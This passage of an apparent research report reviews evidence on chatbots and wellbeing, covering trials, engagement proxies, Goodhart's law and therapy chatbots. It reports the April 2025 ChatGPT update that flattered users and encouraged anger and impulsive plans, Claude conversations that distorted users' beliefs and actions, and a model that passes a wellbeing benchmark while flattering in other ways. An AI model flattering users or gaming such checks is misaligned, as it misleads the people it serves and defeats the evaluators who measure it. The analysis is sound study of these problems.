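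The main weakness is that 26 per cent of the control group dropped out, against 14 per cent of the others, probably because the control group had less money to lose by leaving. If the dropouts had become less lonely than those who stayed, the control group would look lonelier than it was. This could account for part of the effect of 0.10 but seems unlikely to account for all of it, because the extra dropouts would need to have improved by about three-quarters of a standard deviation more than those who stayed. Participants also knew what they had given up and may have made a special effort to see people during an unusual fortnight, so a permanent change might have a different effect.

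The Flourish trial found that adding a chatbot reduced loneliness, while this trial found that removing chatbots reduced it. Both findings can be true because Flourish's chatbot, Sunnie, tells students to thank or compliment someone, while ChatGPT answers questions users would otherwise have asked a friend.

### Following users over time

Trials rarely last more than a few weeks, so researchers also survey people who have chosen to use chatbots for longer. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters such as fictional heroes or romantic partners, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so and to confide in them more. Those most involved at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, which was associated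 with lower wellbeing.

These links are weak. A one-standard-deviation rise in how intensively people used the chatbots was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people, and each standard deviation more of that time was associated with about 0.15 standard deviations higher wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a fall in wellbeing of under 0.03 standard deviations. Chatbot use at the first survey didn't directly predict wellbeing at the second.

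Surveys like this can't show what caused what, even when they follow the same people over time. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and 40 per cent of the lonely try an AI companion but only 10 per cent of the others do. Half of the 160 users would then be lonely, compared with one in seven of the 840 non-users, even if the chatbot had no effect on loneliness. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for people's wellbeing at the start, which removes some of this problem. But they measured time with others and chatbot use in the same follow-up survey, so someone who moved to a new city, lost touch with friends and then turned to a chatbot would produce the same pattern as someone whose chatbot had replaced their friends.

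Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) covered more typical users, surveying 2,192 people who used Claude in March 2026 and 624 of them again six months later. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, participants rated their life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships, and the researchers compared the answers with records of their activity on Claude. How much people used Claude had almost no relation to their wellbeing. Wellbeing was more closely related to how deliberately, rather than habitually, they said they used it.

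*有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, gives the strongest of these correlations as 0.36, with self-knowledge, which amounts to about 13 per cent of the variation between people. But people who think well of themselves, or who give high scores to everything, may report both knowing themselves and using AI deliberately, so advice to use AI more deliberately might change nothing. Huxiu also reports that relationships didn't change over the six months, while people's sense of their own capability slipped from 4.21 to 4.12. The fall was three times as large among people aged 18 to 24. There was no comparison group of people who don't use AI, so the results can't show whether Claude caused the fall, and the 28 per cent who answered the second survey may not be typical of the rest.

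Like the trials, these surveys questioned only the person using the chatbot. If a man's AI companion makes him happier and his wife miserable, researchers who ask only him could count it as a success.

### Why the results differ

The main trials disagree less than they seem to once their designs are set side by side.

| What the trial tested | What the comparison group did | Total time with the chatbot | Main result, in standard deviations |
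|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on a personal problem | Talked to the same model about hobbies | 20 minutes | Wellbeing −0.02 after 2–3 weeks |
| Daily relationship advice | Used the same chatbot without personalisation | 75–100 minutes over five days | Closeness to the chatbot +0.19 a day in all groups |
| A warm AI companion | Talked to a colder version, or only once | 100–200 minutes over four weeks | No discernible benefit to health |
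| A coaching app | Joined a waiting list | 30–120 minutes over six weeks | Positive feelings +0.33 |
| Giving up AI | Gave it up for one day | None for 14 days | Loneliness −0.10 |

Time spent with the chatbot does not explain why only the coaching app improved mood. Its users seem to have spent less time chatting than people in the companion trial, whose wellbeing didn't improve. More hours don't guarantee a benefit either. Building Strong Families included 30 or more hours of classes, far more time than any trial in the table, and did not improve couples' relationships on average.

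The comparison group probably matters more. Suppose an app raises mood by 0.05 standard deviations through its exercises and by another 0.15 because users feel that something is paying attention to them. Suppose also that disappointment lowers the mood of people on a waiting list by 0.10. The app's measured effect would be 0.30 against the waiting list, but only 0.05 against a chat about hobbies that gives people just as much attention. The Security Institute's trial used the stricter comparison, and might have reported a benefit against a waiting list.

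The volunteers also differed. The Flourish participants were all college students, about four in five of them women, and loneliness at college tends to ease as a term goes on. Most participants in the advice trial were taking a paid survey and had no crisis to solve, so there was less room for advice to help. The trial of giving up AI accepted only people willing to do so for $40 a week. This excluded anyone who found the idea unbearable, and giving up AI might have changed those people's lives most.

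Results also depend on when researchers ask. If the advice trial had stopped after the conversation, researchers would have concluded that discussing problems with AI makes people feel worse than chatting about hobbies. Laboratory studies that measure loneliness right after a conversation have found that chatbots reduce it, but a brief lift in mood may be gone by the next day. Effects can also appear late. In the trial of giving up AI, people felt more competent and more in charge of their lives two weeks after it ended, but not on the last day.

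Finally, the trials that measured wellbeing after people talked to a chatbot all used models from 2024, which are much weaker than today's. Better models may give better advice, but that isn't certain. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked people with experience of advising others, such as teachers and counsellors, to judge replies to 50 Reddit posts about self-discipline without knowing who had written them. The judges ranked replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the top-voted human comments, but preferred the older GPT-4o to GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy. They couldn't know, however, whether the advice would have helped the people who asked for it. Kirk and colleagues compared 100 models and found that they became friendlier between 2023 and 2025, so newer ones could plausibly encourage more attachment.

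### Room for better help

These trials may understate what AI could do, because they mostly tested brief, generic help on people who hadn't asked for it. Three-quarters of the people in the advice trial said they had acted on a chatbot's advice after a 20-minute conversation, so chatbots could do a lot of good if their advice were good enough. A human counsellor would ask the following week whether a suggestion had worked, but a single conversation gives a chatbot little chance to get that feedback.

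Some evidence supports this view. In the advice trial, people whose chatbot had their personal details scored 0.05 higher at the follow-up than people whose chatbot didn't, although they still did no better than the hobby group. Those details came from only a few questionnaires, and a chatbot that had followed someone's life for a year would have far more information. But participants in the DeepMind trial were at first less inclined to take advice from the personalised chatbots, so knowing more about someone doesn't always help.

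The evidence is stronger for help that doesn't use AI. Brian Doss's online programmes gave both partners a structured course on a problem they wanted to solve. Among couples already in trouble, the programmes raised relationship satisfaction by about half a standard deviation, though again compared with a waiting list. A chatbot could guide a couple through a similar course and answer questions between sessions. Hearing from both partners would also make it harder for the chatbot to take one side. None of the trials above tested a chatbot used this way.

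Small effects would be hard to detect but could still matter. Halving an effect quadruples the number of people a trial needs. If an effect of 0.2 takes about 400 people in each group, as with the gratitude lists, an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,400. Measuring people before and after reduces these numbers, but Flourish, with fewer than 250 in each group, could not have reliably detected an effect of 0.05. Yet if advice raised life satisfaction by that much for a year, each person would gain about 0.09 points, worth nearly £1,200 at the British Treasury's valuation. A fall of the same size because people saw less of their friends would be an equal loss, and the trials so far can't rule out either.

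A better trial would recruit people with a real decision or quarrel, and randomly offer them several months of AI help, the same amount of time with a human adviser, or neither. It would follow both partners for at least a year, even if they separated, and ask each how they were doing. This would be expensive, and the model tested would be out of date by the time the results came in. Researchers could partly solve the second problem by letting the model improve during the trial and measuring the effect of the service as people receive it.

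## What happens when a system optimises a stand-in for wellbeing

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A year-long trial would have been too slow to guide any of them. Companies judge such changes within days or weeks, so they rely on proxies that users generate immediately and in large quantities, such as clicks, time spent, ratings and return visits.

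Social media companies also optimise a stand-in when they rank posts by predicted engagement (clicks, comments, viewing time and so on). *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven platforms. Platforms typically test a ranking change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. Such changes usually move general wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations would take about 40,000 people answering questionnaires in each group, while clicks cost nothing to collect. Ranking by engagement also keeps people on the platform. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, their time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months.

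### Choosing by a weak proxy

Suppose a proxy has a correlation of 0.3 with how much each post improves readers' wellbeing, and both follow bell curves. The top 1 per cent of posts on the proxy average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean on it. Their average on wellbeing is

0.3 × 2.7 ≈ 0.8 standard deviations above the mean

Choosing the top 1 per cent of posts by wellbeing itself would have given an average of 2.7. About one in five of the posts chosen by the proxy are worse for readers than the average post. Still, random selection would average zero, so even a weak proxy does much better while the correlation holds.

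It may not hold among the highest scores, and it may change once people know what the system rewards. Suppose a feed chooses from 100 posts and ranks them by comments:

| Type of post | Comments on each | Effect on readers | Number at first | Number after publishers adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 1 | 0 | 82 | 62 |
| Family news | 10 | +1 | 15 | 15 |
| Quarrels | 20 | −1 | 3 | 23 |

At first, the number of comments on a post and its effect on readers have a correlation of 0.31 across the 100 posts. Yet when a feed shows the three most commented posts, all three are quarrels. Publishers then notice what gets attention and turn 20 of the dull posts into quarrels. The correlation falls to −0.53, so choosing posts at random would now be better for readers than choosing the most commented.

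This is an example of Goodhart's law. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, when writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments use them for control. People now usually put it more simply, saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Some proxies still work as targets, especially when nobody can raise the proxy without also producing the thing it stands for.

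### When people do one thing and want another

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform can fail its users even if it only wants to make them happy, because it infers what they want from what they do. In their example, a party guest empties a bowl of crisps and the host refills it. The guest may like crisps but may also have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

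In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each post or video, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, and the user then carries on without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides. It gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. On average,

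session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the reflective self wanted and the second covers the items the user watched only on impulse. If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self keeps the user off the platform.

Suppose that W is 1 and v is 1.4, and that a company tries two ways of changing its content:

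| Content | Items the user wanted | Items watched on impulse | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Interesting for longer (q rises) | 7 | 0 | 7 | 2.8 |
| Harder to stop watching (p rises) | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0 |

The company can see session length but not net benefit, so both changes look equally successful. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the only thing a company can do is make its content harder to stop watching, the version with the longest sessions leaves users no better off than if they had stayed away. If the company makes the content any harder to stop watching, users all quit at once, even though engagement had only risen until then.

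Engagement isn't always misleading in this model. If content that is harder to stop watching is also more enjoyable, session length and net benefit can rise together for a while before diverging. The model also assumes that users correctly predict how long they will overstay, so on average they never end up worse off than if they had stayed away. Someone who opens an app every night wrongly believing that she will stop after five videos could end up worse off on average than if she had never opened it.

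The larger assumption is that the reflective self is right about what is good for the person. This is close to Parfit's idea of counting only desires about one's life as a whole. A hedonist would instead judge by which self has the better time, and a man who resolves to watch documentaries but happily watches football may enjoy himself more than if he had kept his resolution.

### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

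In 2018 Facebook changed its proxy, partly to improve wellbeing. In December 2017 two of its researchers had discussed whether time on social media is bad for people (Ginsberg and Burke, 2017, *Hard Questions*). A month later Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the News Feed would favour posts likely to start conversations, especially between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said research had found that interacting with people was better for wellbeing than passively watching videos. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Fortune (2018) reported at the end of January that changes to the feed had already cut time spent by about 5 per cent.

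*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation that used internal documents, describes how Facebook scored "meaningful social interactions" in points. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how the people knew each other. Before those adjustments, a wedding photo with 100 likes would earn 100 points and an argument with ten substantial comments would earn 300.

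Facebook's data scientists found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from 50 to 80 per cent negative. The chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed complained that a divisive post about race had spread widely while its articles on self-care and animals struggled.

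Facebook's own data scientists, who had no traffic to lose, blamed the algorithm's heavy weighting of reshares. The organisations that complained wanted more readers, and BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent. Facebook's spokesman pointed out that politics was also growing angrier for other reasons. The change also had some good effects. People found posts from close friends and relatives more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

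Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 and found no difference in general wellbeing between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. The intended benefit was therefore probably too small to matter much. But the survey can't rule out harm from angrier publishers, because both groups saw posts from the same publishers, who had already adapted to the new ranking. Comparing individual users can't detect an effect that reaches everyone at once, which is the kind of effect Goodhart's law describes.

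In spring 2020 Facebook stopped boosting posts about politics and health based on how likely people were to comment on them or reshare them down a long chain. Early tests had found that this change reduced false content. When an employee proposed doing the same for other topics, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but, according to the employee's memo, would not launch it if it substantially lowered the company's score for meaningful social interactions. The company was protecting the score despite evidence that it rewarded false content.

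### Ranking by what people say they want

If behaviour is a poor guide, a platform could ask people what they want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 806 American Twitter users. Each rated the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed.

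People wanted to see the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones (0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted to see the engagement-ranked political tweets less than the recent political ones (−0.18). The engagement-ranked tweets made them angrier (0.27) and a little happier (0.12), and worsened their opinion of the other political side (−0.17).

The researchers then picked, from the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, the ten that the person most wanted to see. These tweets made people happier and less angry than Twitter's own selection did. They were also less partisan, but almost entirely because the new selection dropped tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced the problem.

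Platforms can choose from far more than twenty tweets, so a real feed ranked this way might do better. But the study measured how people felt after single tweets, which is weak evidence of how they feel about their lives. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured effects over a longer period. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to keep their usual feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit or use one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 American election. Some alternatives favoured posts expressing compassion or curiosity, and another added news from trusted sources.

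Together, the alternative feeds reduced hostility between supporters of different parties by 0.03 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on wellbeing, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.04). Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so a feed designed for social benefit doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform. The browser extension changed feeds only on desktop computers. Participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones, which probably shrank the effects.

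These results suggest that reordering a feed has little effect on the average user's wellbeing. A chatbot may have a larger effect, because it writes its replies for one person about that person's own problem.

### The flattering version of ChatGPT

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For an update released on 25 April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

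OpenAI thinks the user ratings and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. That is plausible, since people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred replies that took their side. OpenAI did not catch the flaw before launch because the update had done well on its usual tests, none of which specifically measured flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that people who tried the new version preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers had said the update felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

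Withdrawing the update did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI returned to its March version, which Altman had also called too sycophantic. In August it released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by October the head of ChatGPT had told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and that an internal memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

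A month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives some reason to doubt that return visits show ChatGPT is useful. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use it more, but either way heavy use was not a sign of wellbeing.

Anthropic found a similar gap between ratings and later regret. It looked for Claude conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, for example when Claude confirms without question that a partner is manipulative or writes a confrontational message for the user to send. Severe cases were rare, from about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs to 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Milder cases were much more common, and cases of all kinds were most frequent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

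Users tended to rate the riskier conversations favourably. But when they seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or sent the messages it wrote, the share of positive ratings fell below the usual level, and some said they instantly regretted doing so. People who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably.

The people who press these buttons may not be typical users, and the company used automatic classifiers to infer from the text what users had done. The pattern is still what one would expect if people rate a reply by how it feels at the time. A company could correct some of this by waiting to see whether people regret a decision, but that doesn't help when they never discover the mistake.

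### Remedies and the proxies they create

The most common remedy is to ask users directly. Facebook's *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (2016) reports that the company was asking tens of thousands of people a day to rate stories from one to five stars. Platforms can't survey every user about every post, so they train models to predict the answers and rank posts by those predictions. Cunningham and colleagues report that five of the seven platforms at their workshop used such surveys, and that one platform's predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with users' answers.

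At that accuracy, the top 1 per cent of posts by predicted answer would average about 0.5 standard deviations above the mean on people's real answers. If the real answers have a correlation of 0.3 with wellbeing, and the predictions are related to wellbeing only through those answers, the gain in wellbeing would be about 0.16 standard deviations. Even if survey answers are a better measure of wellbeing than clicks, a feed that ranks posts by predicted answers may lose most of that advantage.

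The wording of survey questions matters too. Most posts qualify as "worth your time", so asking about that barely separates good posts from very good ones. Platforms have also chosen questions partly because the answers matched what they already considered good quality. Surveys have still improved what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether people were likely to call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent, though that is not a measure of wellbeing.

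Another approach is to measure the same behaviour over a longer period. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, viewing time was 0.5 per cent lower after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and begun to rise. Facebook removed some quality filters for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. Long-term retention therefore seems to be a better proxy than short-term clicks, perhaps because people eventually leave services that annoy them. But they may stay on a service that is bad for them because their friends are there, or because they can't stop using it.

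Limits on use don't require a system to predict what people want. In August 2025 OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions, without publishing any evidence of their effect. Few people adopt voluntary limits. At Instagram, 0.72 per cent of users hid the number of likes on posts when hiding them was optional, but 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default. In an internal study, hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 per cent and had no effect on general wellbeing. Limiting use also makes sense only if less time is better, which in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues is true of content that resembles crisps but not of content that resembles salad.

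After the April update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics look good. This remedy is different because it lets people veto a launch that the proxy favours. It works only if the company uses that veto even when a rival is gaining users.

Researchers are also building wellbeing benchmarks, which test how chatbots behave towards vulnerable or dependent users. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) covers ten models and gives separate results for adults and teenagers. In its test of emotional dependence, a model loses marks if it expresses love, undermines the user's other relationships or encourages a teenager to keep secrets from their parents. Another test checks whether a model helps users think for themselves or does their thinking for them.

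Such tests can catch harmful behaviour before a launch, as a test for flattery might have done in April 2025. But they assess what a chatbot writes, so a good score doesn't show that its users are better off. A model trained to pass could stop using pet names but keep flattering people in other ways. The criteria also amount to an objective list that includes independence and human company. The test designers had to choose what went on that list, though they may well have chosen correctly.

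*Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for wellbeing, proposes asking willing users how they are doing days or weeks after a conversation. Researchers would first use the answers to evaluate models, and would use them for training only after validating them. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) recommends several measures of how people's lives are going, including how the gains are shared. Using several measures makes it harder to raise the total by exploiting a flaw in one. But someone still has to decide how much each measure counts, and Facebook's problems began with a similar decision.

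Delayed questions measure wellbeing much better than a thumbs-up does, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could collect enough answers to compare two versions of a chatbot. Training a chatbot on those answers is riskier, because it can raise people's later ratings by giving good advice, but also by persuading them to expect less from life or convincing them that they chose well. If it wrongly persuades the woman that her boyfriend is manipulating her, and she leaves him and never finds out, she may say a month later that the advice was excellent.

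## What data-driven systems can do without a reliable outcome measure

Collecting more ratings cancels out random noise, but it does not correct an error that pushes all the ratings in the same direction, as when a chatbot teaches its users to expect less from life.

### What more people can fix

Noise makes real effects look smaller. It widens the spread of scores without moving the averages, so an effect expressed in standard deviations shrinks by the square root of the measure's reliability. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 per cent level, a trial with two groups needs

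people in each group ≈ 15.7 ÷ (reliability × true effect size²)

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which follows from those two percentages. With a perfect measure, a trial of a treatment with a true effect of 0.2 needs 15.7 ÷ 0.04, or about 390 people in each group. With a reliability of 0.6, roughly that of a single life satisfaction question, it needs about 650. Researchers can also ask each person four times and average the answers. If the errors are unrelated, the average has a reliability of about 0.86, and the trial needs about 460 people in each group.

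Suppose a coaching course has no effect on how people feel, but its daily exercises teach them to rate an ordinary week a 7 instead of a 6.7. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the course will seem to have an effect of 0.17 standard deviations. A trial with 100 people in each group would give a plausible range of −0.11 to 0.44, and the researchers would rightly say they couldn't tell whether the course worked. With 10,000 people in each group, the range would be 0.14 to 0.19, and they would wrongly conclude that it did.

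### Uses that survive an imperfect measure

A randomised trial can use a flawed scale if the treatment doesn't change how people use the scale. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, randomly assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to a therapy chatbot called Kai, to group therapy or to a waiting list for 12 weeks. On a 21-point anxiety scale, the average fell from 7.2 to 6.3 with Kai and rose from 7.5 to 8.7 on the waiting list. More than half of the gap came from the waiting list getting worse, which a study of Kai's users alone would have missed. Anxiety rose just as much in group therapy, so Kai's advantage probably didn't come only from the attention its users received. But Kai also teaches mindfulness and positive psychology, which encourage people to judge their feelings less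 harshly, and that could change how they answer the questions as well as how they feel.

Another safeguard is to require several measures to agree. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared three weeks of a therapy chatbot, three weeks of ChatGPT and no treatment among 147 adults, measuring depression with two questionnaires. Compared with no treatment, the therapy chatbot lowered depression scores by 0.47 standard deviations on one questionnaire and 0.25 on the other, and raised wellbeing by 0.12. Only the first result was statistically significant. If the researchers had used only that questionnaire, they could have reported a clear success. The disagreement may be due to chance, since groups of about 45 are only large enough to reliably detect effects of about 0.6 or larger.

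Agreement between measures helps only if they don't share errors. If a useless treatment has a 5 per cent chance of looking effective on each of two measures, and their errors are unrelated, it will pass both about once in 400 trials. If the errors are identical, it will pass both once in 20. Three questionnaires from a man who knows he got the treatment are therefore weaker evidence than one questionnaire plus his wife's account of the same weeks.

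The natural comparison for one person is her own past. Suppose a woman rates each day with her boyfriend from 0 to 10, and her ratings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Two single days will typically differ by about 2.1 points from chance alone, but two monthly averages by only about 0.4. A fall of one point from one month to the next is therefore probably real, as long as she still means the same thing by a 6, which is safer to assume over a month than over two years. She can also test a possible cause by flipping a coin each week to decide whether they put their phones away at dinner. She can't test irreversible decisions this way, such as leaving him.

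Large datasets are good for testing old theories, because ordinary noise can hide a weak link but not a strong one. In the national surveys that Großmann and colleagues cite, similarity in personality explained under 0.5 per cent of the differences in how satisfied people were with their relationships. If the satisfaction scores had a reliability of only 0.6, correcting for that would still leave the figure under about 0.8 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.6). Correcting for noise in the personality scores might double it, but similarity would still hardly matter. This reasoning fails when one source of error affects both things the theory connects. If people's overall feeling about a partner affects their answers about both trust and satisfaction, it exaggerates the link between the two, and a larger dataset only makes that exaggerated link look more certain.

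Severe harm can be recorded with a yes-or-no question instead of a fine scale. Hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists would nearly always agree that a woman whose partner beats her is worse off for it. Software that detects such harm is useful if a person checks each alarm. Kai's software flags signs of acute distress, and licensed clinicians review the flags and can step in. Suppose 20 of 10,000 users are in danger, and the software flags 18 of them along with 100 others. Most of the alarms are false, but a few clinicians can read 118 conversations, and a needless phone call does little harm. The same error rate would be unacceptable if the software called the police by itself.

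### A narrower target

Depression is easier to work on than wellbeing because clinicians largely agree on what to measure and on when a score is worrying. One standard questionnaire, the PHQ-9, covers how often in the past two weeks someone has had each of nine symptoms, such as poor sleep or feeling hopeless. Scores run from 0 to 27, and 10 is a common cutoff for concern. A clinician can check these self-reported answers in an interview, but nobody can check whether a person's rating of their own life is correct.

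In March 2025 a team at Dartmouth College led by Nicholas Jacobson published the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. For four weeks, 106 people used the chatbot, Therabot, while 104 others had no access to it (Dartmouth, *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial*, 2026). All had depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Among Therabot users, symptoms of depression fell by 51 per cent on average, symptoms of anxiety by 31 per cent and concerns related to eating disorders by 19 per cent. Participants said they could trust the chatbot about as much as a mental health professional (Dartmouth, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, 2025).

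The 51 per cent figure is relative to people's own scores at the start of the trial. People often join a trial when they feel worst, so some would have recovered anyway. The published paper reports that after four weeks depression scores had fallen by about 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it. Access to the app accounts for a little over half of the Therabot group's improvement. That is still a large benefit, with effect sizes of about 0.6 to 0.9 across the three conditions, well above anything the Flourish coaching app achieved.

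Nobody seems to have published a replication. Jacobson's team has more trials finishing or about to start. Valley News' *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, people could use Therabot only in approved research studies, and that Jacobson's colleague Michael Heinz could not say whether it would ever go on sale. The team warns that such systems can endanger people in a crisis unless clinicians oversee them.

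Trials of other chatbots have mostly found smaller benefits. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 20 randomised trials of generative AI. The review found an average effect of 0.21 on depression, which was not distinguishable from zero under a stricter calculation, and no significant effect on anxiety. The reviewers judged 14 of the trials to be at high risk of bias. Few trials followed people for more than three months, and most reported little about safety.

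Two other reviews found larger effects on depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found an average effect of 0.40 on depression across ten trials, but almost zero on anxiety. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* found 0.46 across 11 trials, but those trials disagreed so much that the effect in a new setting could plausibly be anything from a benefit of 1.50 to a harm of 0.58. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports a trial in which a chatbot did not help with anxiety or depression around childbirth.

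Therabot may be better than the others. Its developers have worked on it since 2019 and based its training on established methods of therapy. But its comparison group received no treatment, which usually makes a treatment look more effective. When Kuta and colleagues included ChatGPT as a comparison, it reduced depression scores by 0.44 standard deviations, almost as much as the specialised therapy chatbot.

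Agreed cutoffs can mislead too. In the Kai trial, 58 per cent of the students in the chatbot group who started above the cutoff for post-traumatic stress were below it by the end, but these symptoms improved no more with Kai than in the other groups. Someone who scores just above a cutoff can cross it by chance. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* describes the same problem in a trial with young adults, where anxiety fell with both AI therapy and a peer counsellor, but neither group clearly did better than people who had no treatment.

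Relieving symptoms does not reliably make people happy. In the review that Yesil summarises, chatbots reduced unpleasant feelings but did not significantly increase pleasant ones. Flourish raised positive feelings without reducing depression. We don't need a theory of the good life to value a system that treats depression well, but its success does not show that it could tell someone how to live.

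### Asking which life people would choose

People can say which of two lives they prefer without giving either a number, so differences in how they use rating scales matter less. In 2012, Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones asked people which of two options they would choose and which would make them happier. One scenario offered a job that paid $80,000 and left time for 7.5 hours of sleep, or one that paid $140,000 and left time for six. The two answers usually matched, but people sometimes chose the option they expected to make them less happy, for reasons such as purpose, control over their lives or their family's happiness.

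In 2014 Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Nichole Szembrot proposed an index of wellbeing based on such choices. They asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of options that differed in several aspects of life, then estimated how much weight people gave each aspect. The index then changes over time like this:

change in index = sum over all aspects of (weight of aspect × change in the person's rating of it)

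If people would give up two points of freedom to gain one point of health, health has a weight of 2 and freedom a weight of 1. A man whose health falls by one point while his freedom rises by three then gains 3 − 2 = 1 point on the index. Happiness and life satisfaction had high weights in the study, but so did family, health, security, freedom and living by one's values. A happiness score alone therefore leaves out much of what people want. The weights come from people's choices instead of from a researcher, but people still have to rate each aspect, which brings back the problems of scale use.

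Asking thousands of people to make thousands of choices is expensive. A language model could make the choices cheaply if it chose as people do. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.4 does. They wrote 28 life stories of a few paragraphs each, covering work, family, friendships and death, then randomly varied the person's income, age at death, health, hardship at work and year of birth. About 3,000 Americans read pairs of stories and said which life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4 chose from the same pairs, either immediately or after reasoning. The human results weren't yet public, so the model could not have learned them in training.

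| Compared with one person's choice | Share of choices that match |
|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 61% |
| GPT-5.4's immediate choice | 66% |
| GPT-5.4's choice after reasoning | 68% |
| The same person's choice four weeks later | 74% |

GPT-5.4 predicted a stranger's choice better than another person's choice did, but this doesn't mean that it understands people better than they understand each other. Any predictor that consistently follows the majority will predict a stranger's choice better than a randomly chosen person's choice does, because people's answers are partly random and their tastes differ. If someone answers deliberately 70 per cent of the time and guesses otherwise, their two answers to the same question will correlate at 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, which is what the researchers found. After allowing for guesses, the researchers estimated that, on average, 80 per cent of people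 preferred one story in a pair and 20 per cent the other. GPT-5.4's answers are much less random, and the researchers estimate that it correctly inferred the majority's preference in 86 to 92 per cent of pairs.

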